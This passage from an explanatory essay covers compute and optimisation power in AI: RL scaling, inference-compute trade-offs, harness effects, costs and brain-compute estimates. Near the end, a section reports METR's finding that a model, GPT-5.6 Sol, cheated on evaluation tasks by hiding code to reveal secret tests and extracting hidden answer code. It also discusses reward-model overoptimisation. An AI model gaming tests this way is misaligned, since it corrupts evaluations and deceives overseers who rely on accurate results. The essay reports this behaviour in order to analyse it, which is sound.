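R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In their best recipe, B was about 2. The model then gets 20% of the possible gain with half of C_mid, 80% with twice C_mid and 94% with four times C_mid. Beyond that, more compute of the same kind achieves almost nothing.

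The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The run was small by frontier standards, since pre-training Llama 3 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on slower chips.

The ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of problems. Early in the study, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer attempts slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling, so the worse settings would have looked better in a small test. A larger mixture-of-experts model passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

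In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord is much more pessimistic about the returns to RL compute. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, and inferred the scale of the compute axes because OpenAI had removed the numbers. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart for o3 shows a similar slope.

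Ord then uses two estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute helps about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much RL compute.

Such increases added little to total training compute while RL was a small part of it. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, making it ten times larger raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. In October 2025, Ord expected that the other leading companies could perhaps increase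 RL tenfold once more without adding much to their total.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that data on RL scaling is limited and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. The 10,000-fold figure comes mainly from one company's charts for one kind of test, and the millionfold figure combines it with other rough estimates. The leading models have kept improving since Ord made his forecast, but their developers don't publish enough about RL compute for outsiders to test it.

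Ord's estimate also doesn't account for the effect of pre-training on the return on RL, which newer experiments have shown. Shen and colleagues pre-trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pre-training loss did better after the same amount of RL. Models pre-trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

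In the chess experiments, the best split of a small compute budget gave most of it to pre-training. The best share for RL rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. These models are tiny, so the percentages may not apply to frontier systems, but more pre-training probably makes RL more productive there too.

It is also hard to tell early in a run whether a ceiling is near. Cheng and colleagues fitted both Khatri's curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. When they continued to step 350, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off. Forecasts were reliable for maths tests but less so for coding and planning.

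### The supply of tasks

A training environment is a task together with everything needed to attempt and score it. For a maths problem, this is little more than the question and the answer. For an agent that works with software, it may be a working copy of the software, a set of files and a program that checks whether the agent did the job properly.

Training environments become less useful as a model gets better at them. Khatri and colleagues reused about 52,000 problems several times and retired the ones that had become easy. Tasks that are too hard don't help either, because a model that always fails gets no usable feedback. In Shen and colleagues' collection of chess puzzles, the models rarely solved any in the hardest of the five groups. A developer therefore needs a continuing supply of tasks that the current model solves some of the time, and these become harder to build as models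 improve.

Longer tasks also delay feedback. Ord cites Steve Newman's point that a model practising on month-long projects would get only one bit of feedback each month. Running many copies in parallel would give more bits per month, but each attempt would still take a month and use just as much compute.

Self-play avoids this shortage in Go because a stronger opponent is automatically a harder task. Most office work has no opponent and no rule that decides who won. The leading laboratories could be spending heavily on environments. Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, but there is no public breakdown of that spending, so it is difficult to judge how much the supply of tasks limits them.

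### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If RL only improves reliability, the original model should solve as many problems as the RL-trained model when *k* is large enough.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in maths, coding and visual reasoning. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of one maths benchmark than its RL-trained version.

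Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to zero. The average success rate in one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 out of 25. Unlike the RL-trained models, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) beat its base model at every number of attempts.

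Later experiments found cases where RL does widen the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train a model on maths, and its success rate on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, rose from 3.8% to 9.9% in one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. The same training narrowed the range of 2024 AIME problems the model could solve. They also cite ProRL, an earlier project that reported a wider range after prolonged training.

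Cheng and colleagues then compared the methods the models used on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. After RL, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a method that the base model had not used on that question. On one coding problem, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's attempts used a faster binary search. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of sets of 16 attempts.

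Chess gives a more direct view because Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why success in one attempt rose while success within 16 attempts barely changed for the larger models.

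Developers can also combine RL with distillation. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then uses RL to make the new approach reliable. The method improved success in three model families, both when models had one attempt at each problem and when they had 256. Because the teacher supplied the new reasoning, the result doesn't show that RL alone could have found it.

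The dispute is partly about how rare a solution must be to count as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, so "new" can only mean too rare to find in practice. Measuring optimisation power doesn't require such a threshold. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts and RL makes it succeed almost every time, the gain is about 10 bits, whether or not the solution counts as new. The user also no longer needs 1,024 attempts, or a way to recognise the one that worked.

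## Compute used when the system runs

Inference compute can partly substitute for training compute. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, a user can run a thousand attempts instead of waiting for a better-trained model. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, excluding attention, Llama 3 405B uses 8.1 × 10^14 FLOP to generate 1,000 tokens and about 4 × 10^19 to generate 50 million. Training the model took roughly a million times as much compute as generating the 50 million tokens.

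*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists the main uses of extra inference compute: generating several answers, deliberating longer, searching through partial solutions, and checking or reranking the results. Agents can also run tools, keep notes and divide a job among several copies of a model. The benefit of these methods depends largely on whether the system can tell a good result from a bad one.

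### Many attempts and one answer

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. In general, reaching 95% takes about 3/*p* attempts, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

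The formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success on half the problems in a test and no chance on the other half. The average success rate is 10%. Putting that average into the formula gives a success rate of almost 100% after 100 attempts, but the model can't solve more than 50% of the problems however many attempts it makes.

A correct answer among *k* answers is useful only if someone can pick it out. A user who picks at random is right with probability *p*, however many answers there are. Taking the most common answer works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. But if it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, sampling more answers makes the wrong one more likely to be the most common.

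An unreliable checker also limits what extra attempts can achieve. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then an accepted answer is right with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right only about half the time. Extra attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

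*InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests how well agents organise scattered information. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did each task three times, using the reference answer to pick the best run raised the average score by 4.5 points. Without the reference answer, a majority vote raised the score by 0.5 points and a consensus of the three runs lowered it by 0.2, though both methods used three times as many tokens as a single run. Real users have no reference answer, so they would miss nearly all of the possible gain.

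### Serial and parallel work

Independent attempts can run in parallel, while longer reasoning is serial because each step builds on earlier ones. The two approaches can differ greatly in efficiency.

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the earlier 20-step task in 12% of attempts. For a 95% chance that at least one attempt succeeds, it needs 24 parallel attempts, or up to 480 steps. If the model can check each step and redo the ones it got wrong, it finishes the task in about 22 steps on average. As with the panel of switches that each had a lamp, feedback along the way saves most of the search. Without such feedback, the model may just spend longer on a wrong approach.

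Parallel work has the advantage in speed. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared longer reasoning with majority voting across parallel answers, using a 32-billion-parameter model on school competition maths. Longer reasoning used tokens more efficiently, but voting could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

To produce one token, AI chips have to read all of a model's active parameters from memory. For Llama 3 405B that is 810 gigabytes, which takes 16 H100s at least 15 milliseconds. At their peak arithmetic speed, they could do the calculations for that token about 300 times faster. The chips can use the spare time to work on other texts, since one reading of the parameters serves all of them. Parallel attempts therefore take little chip time per token, while a long chain of reasoning has a minimum duration that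 more chips can reduce only so far.

### Trading training for inference

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) gave an early measurement of how far training compute can replace compute used when the system runs. Jones trained game-playing programs with different amounts of compute, then varied how much tree search they did before each move. In tree search, a program explores possible continuations from the current position and concentrates on the more promising ones. On a 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Search could be reduced this way until the program examined a single position per move, the minimum amount of search.

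This rate also determines how to reach a given strength with the least total compute. Let *T* be the training compute, *t* the compute per game and *n* the number of games the program will play. Since log10 15 is 1.18, *t* falls in proportion to 1/*T*^1.18. Raising *T* by 1% adds 0.01*T* to the training compute and removes about 0.0118*nt* from the compute used in games, so the total is lowest when *T* = 1.18*nt*, with slightly more compute going to training than to all the games together. A program that will play only a few games should therefore have less training and more search per game than one that will play many.

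The classic study for language models, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024), tested two methods: searching for solutions with a second model that scored each step, and having the model revise its answer. The better method depended on how difficult the problem was. Choosing the method and the amount of compute to suit each problem used compute more than four times as efficiently as best-of-*n*. With total FLOP held equal, a small model with extra inference compute could beat a model 14 times larger, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time.

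*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes repeated sampling in the scaling law and concludes that developers who expect to sample many answers should train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. A model with a fifth of the parameters can make five attempts with the compute that the larger model uses for one. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success and a reliable checker is available, five attempts succeed 67% of the time.

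Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from moving to reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pre-training compute in OpenAI's GPT series. They then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which was probably the same model with added reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the central estimate of the gain was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute, with a range from no gain to 100-fold.

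Part of this gain comes from using more compute for each answer. Ho and Berg could separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer reasoning because users could turn extended reasoning on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two contributed about equally, which would make each equivalent to roughly a threefold increase in pre-training compute. The calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Reasoning gave essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch checked. It barely helped with guessing where a photograph was taken or with writing fiction.

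Extended reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. If that increase is worth as much as tripling pre-training compute, and the relationship continues to hold, replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would take 100 to 400 times as many tokens. Jones's figure for replacing a tenfold increase was 15 times, and the estimates that Ord used for language models imply about 32 times. These rates come from different tasks and methods. Snell's result suggests that even one model has no single rate, because inference compute is worth much less on problems the model almost never solves.

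### Performance against token budget

Agents can use far more inference compute than a model that answers a single question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger token budgets than usual on computer-security tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

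When the success rate grows logarithmically with the number of tokens, further gains soon require far more tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At the same rate, the next 25 percentage points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, extended the tests to other subjects. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

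An agent also needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. Across 289 software and security tasks, AISI fitted a power law between tokens and human time, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. It also estimates roughly that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These estimates rise faster than the fitted law, since even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

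A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which distorts a popular measure called the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a person. On AISI's security tasks, the leading models' time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in time horizon over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

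This last result makes it harder to say how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute. If better-trained models gain more from each additional token, each kind of compute makes the other more useful as well as substituting for it. However, newer models did worse than older ones on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. AISI also notes that earlier results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggest the gains from very large token budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

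AISI's paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares several ways of using an inference compute budget. Letting an agent submit more than once improved results on most benchmarks, while the value of longer runs, parallel attempts and outside feedback varied. In some of these tests, the agent learned whether its last submission was correct. An agent in ordinary use often doesn't get that feedback, so the results of those tests may overstate what it would achieve.

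### One model in two harnesses

The software around a model, called a harness, determines what the model can remember, which tools it can run and when it has to stop. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is an unusually clear test of how much the harness matters. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports results for the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which condenses the earlier parts of a long conversation so that the model can continue working.

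| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At maximum reasoning effort, switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. On the games it solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. In the Standard harness, the model probably used much of its compute repeating reasoning it had already done.

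More reasoning also made the whole run cheaper in the adapter, and maximum effort was the cheapest setting in the Standard harness too. This is probably because a model that thinks longer before each move needs fewer moves. Inference compute per step and per task can therefore change in opposite directions.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the gain from preserving the model's reasoning and turning on compaction. When Astra came out, many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, still a very large improvement over Sol.

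ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It checked the predictions against what happened in the game. The route-finding program is ordinary software, so once it is written it can search through thousands of routes with very little compute. ARC Prize treats the results from this harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers had no such help.

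None of these changes altered Astra's parameters or its training compute. An estimate of optimisation power based on training alone would be the same for both harnesses, so it makes more sense to attribute the power to the whole system.

### How many copies can run

After training, the same parameters can run on many machines at once. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. The hardware used to train a model can therefore run hundreds or thousands of instances of it, each able to serve many users. Doubling the available compute can double the number of instances, and using some of it for training can also make each instance better.

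Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers". The calculation divides the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by the number a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. The estimate applies only to tasks the models can already do. It is better understood as an amount of work than as a number of people, because 7 million copies of a model that can't solve a problem may all fail in the same way.

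World capacity is much larger. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the chips in existence at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model like Kimi K2.6. The range is wide because each token takes more compute when the prompt is long. If each copy of the model wrote 50 tokens a second, the chips could run between 10 million and 400 million copies, provided they did nothing else.

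Copies that divide a job also have to wait for one another. If a tenth of the work has to be done one step at a time, a million copies can't finish the job more than ten times faster than one. Copies must also exchange their findings, which uses more tokens, and one copy's mistake can mislead the rest. Good measurements of cooperating copies are scarce. In August 2025, Epoch AI observed that many such systems relied on elaborate prompts, and predicted that developers would start training models to work together.

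### What inference costs

Training is a one-off cost, but users pay for inference every time they use the model. If a developer spends an extra $100 million on training and the model gives a billion answers, the extra training adds 10 cents to the cost of each answer. By contrast, the cost of a hundredfold increase in inference compute, like the one in OpenAI's charts for o1, recurs with every new problem.

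Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so a model that succeeded in 5% of them would cost $200 per success. With a very low token limit, the cost per success is high because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the limit increases, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

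A price of $10 for up to 50 million tokens is more plausible than it may seem, because an agent rereads much of the same text at every step and developers charge less for text the system has recently processed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) lists prices per million tokens of $40 for output, $8 for new input and $0.40 for repeated input. At those prices, 50 million tokens would cost $2,000 if the model wrote them all and $20 if it only reread them.

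Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the slowest of these rates, a result that costs a hundred times too much today would become affordable in a little over two years. Developers also make newer models do more with fewer tokens. OpenAI claims, based on its own comparison, that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

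The hardware is also improving faster for running AI systems than growth in FLOP/s indicates. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity in 8-bit FLOP/s had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure uses an index Epoch AI introduced that month, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

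A benchmark from Artificial Analysis measures the same thing more directly. It replays recorded coding-agent sessions to find how many agents a system can support at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives NVIDIA's results as 61,400 agents per megawatt for its GB300 system and 2,600 for the older H200. NVIDIA had an obvious interest in the comparison.

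Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If that continues, the highest-scoring settings may remain too expensive for most work, even as the cost of any given level of ability falls.

### Searching against a flawed score

More search is harmful if the score that guides it rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a model solves a programming task in 1% of attempts, but in one attempt in 10,000 it writes a worthless program that exploits a bug in the scoring and scores higher than any real solution. Because the system keeps the highest-scoring answer, more attempts make it more likely to choose the worthless program.

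| Attempts | Chance that an exploit appears | Chance that the system keeps a real solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 500 | 5% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The highest mark never falls as the number of attempts grows, so someone watching only the marks would see steady progress.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large scoring model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its verdicts. Then they optimised a language model's answers against one of the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n*, they fitted the large model's score with

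R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over the original model and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. α describes how useful the imitation is at first, and β how quickly its errors take over. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Larger imitations and more training examples delayed the decline.

Best-of-*n* reaches the harmful region slowly. If the peak came at 1,400 attempts, a divergence of about 6.2 nats, the gain would return to zero only at about 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion attempts. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model with far fewer attempts, because each update changes the model that makes the next attempts.

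By 2026, flawed scores had become a practical problem for evaluators. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks used to estimate time horizons at a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

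| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as failures may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if it had not found a shortcut. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the result depends partly on the harness.

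The estimates differ at least 24-fold for the same model and the same attempts because they are based on different rankings of the outcomes. An exploit counts as a success if the goal is a passing score, and finding one can take considerable optimisation power, but it counts as a failure if the goal is working software.

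## The computation done by brains and by evolution

A person's brain also learns for years and then works on particular problems for minutes or days. Forecasters have therefore used it to guess how much compute an equally capable machine would need. Some have also estimated how much computation went into evolving the brain, by adding up the computation done by animals' nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years. Both figures measure optimisation effort, but neither directly shows how much of it a machine would have to repeat.

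### Counting spikes and synapses

Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He wrote the report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts.

His main method is to count signals between brain cells. The brain has about 100 billion neurons. When one fires, it sends an electrical spike along its output fibre to the synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Each spike that reaches a synapse makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire.

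The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. He cites a study which calculates that even 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, so the brain couldn't sustain the rate of about 100 that some older estimates assumed. Multiplying synapses by spikes gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. The simplest model treats each signal as one addition, or 1 FLOP. Allowing 100 FLOP per signal would cover more complicated behaviour at the synapse and several theories of how synapses change during learning, so the full range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

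Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of computation. A simple rule that uses 1 FLOP per neuron every 10 milliseconds needs 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for a neuron's electrical behaviour, uses 120 FLOP per neuron every 0.1 milliseconds, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks this model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

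The true requirement could still be higher. Updating every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, would take at least 10^17 FLOP/s. A neural network trained to imitate one cortical neuron in fine detail needed about 10^10 FLOP/s, which comes to 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain.

Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive. Someone who didn't understand computer chips might apply his method to NVIDIA's V100 by counting one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle. They would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. Counting spikes and synapses could overstate the brain's useful computation in the same way.

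### Checks from energy and vision

The brain's energy supply sets a rough upper limit on how much it can compute. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, so a computer with the same power and temperature could perform at most about 10^21 such FLOPs a second.

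This limit isn't strict, because the brain may not do anything like a FLOP, and some forms of computation erase almost no bits. But several experts told Carlsmith that matching the brain probably takes far fewer FLOP than the number of bits the brain erases.

Another check estimates the computation needed for a part of the nervous system whose job a machine can already do, then scales that up to the whole brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second, with about 100 calculations each time, or 10^9 calculations a second in total. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14. However, neural networks that predict the retina's output spike by spike use far more computation, and scaling them up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Much of the gap may come from the difference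 in tasks, since detecting an edge is easier than reproducing every spike.

Estimating the brain's compute from the visual cortex raises a similar problem. A program that classifies photographs with roughly human accuracy needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second. In one example, Carlsmith assumes that this task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's, and that fully human performance would take 100 times as much compute as the program uses. These figures imply 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and admits that he largely made up the inputs.

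Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. The estimate assumes that somebody has the right software. He does not claim that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s or that a machine would need that much, since a better design than the brain's might need less.

A comparison in FLOP/s also leaves out memory. A single H100 has a peak speed of almost exactly 10^15 FLOP/s, but storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 100 terabytes, which is the combined memory of 1,250 H100s.

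### A lifetime of computation

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. The table compares this lifetime figure with three training runs and shows how much the comparison depends on the FLOP/s estimate for the brain.

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3 405B (2024) | Grok 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 31 times as much | 3,800 times | 50,000 times |
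| 10^15 | 10^24 | 0.3 times | 38 times | 500 times |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.003 times | 0.4 times | 5 times |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | less than a millionth | 0.00004 times | 0.0005 times |

Google trained PaLM in 2022 with more than 10^24 FLOP, the estimate for a human lifetime of brain computation, but PaLM could not match an adult at every cognitive task. Neither could Grok 4, which was trained with 500 times the lifetime estimate. A lifetime's computation is therefore not enough with the methods developers have used, unless the brain does much more than 10^15 FLOP/s. A better learning method might still succeed with 10^24 FLOP or less.

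Most of the extra compute has gone into processing more text, not into making models as large as brains. Llama 3 405B uses about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s when it writes 50 tokens a second, a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's central figure. Its training compute exceeds the lifetime figure because it processed so much text that reading it all at 50 tokens a second would take about 10,000 years. Some of that training gave it knowledge that no single person has, such as the contents of textbooks in dozens of subjects. Current models probably also learn less from each example than people do.

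A newborn brain, moreover, is not a network with random parameters. Evolution has already shaped it, and the lifetime figure leaves that work out.

### What selection can add in a generation

Mutations arise without regard to whether they will help, so all the optimisation in evolution comes from selection. Suppose one offspring in four survives to reproduce. If a genome makes up 1% of the offspring and every animal with it survives, it makes up 4% of the survivors. No genome's share can grow more than fourfold. The KL divergence between the survivors and the offspring is an average of the logarithms of these growth factors, so it cannot exceed log2 4, or 2 bits. In general, if a fraction *s* survives, selection adds at most log2(1/*s*) bits in that generation.

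Real selection usually adds far less, because many deaths are unrelated to genes. Suppose half the offspring carry a useful variant and 26% of them survive, compared with 24% of the others. The variant's share rises from 50% to 52%, which adds about 0.001 bits.

The limit doesn't depend on the size of the population. Doubling the number of animals doubles the computation, but if one in four still survives, selection adds at most 2 bits. Rare useful mutations do turn up sooner in a larger population.

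In a species that reproduces without sex, the limits for each generation add up, so ten generations with a limit of 2 bits each can contribute at most 20 bits. Sex can contribute many more by combining useful variants from different survivors. For example, a very large population might have 100 genes, each with a better version that half the animals carry. In every generation, only the quarter of animals with the most of these better versions survive. Without sex or new mutations, ten generations would leave only the best millionth of the original genomes, which have about 74 better versions each. If the survivors' genes mix freely in every generation, the average rises to about 99. The divergence from the original population is then around 90 bits, although no single round of selection added more than 2.

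Still, the size of a genome limits how much information selection can store in it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. At 2 bits each, that is 750 megabytes, about a thousandth of the space that Llama 3 405B's parameters take up. This is too little to specify 10^14 synapses one by one, so evolution must have supplied general rules for building a brain that learns, and left much of the detail to growth and experience.

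### The figure for evolution

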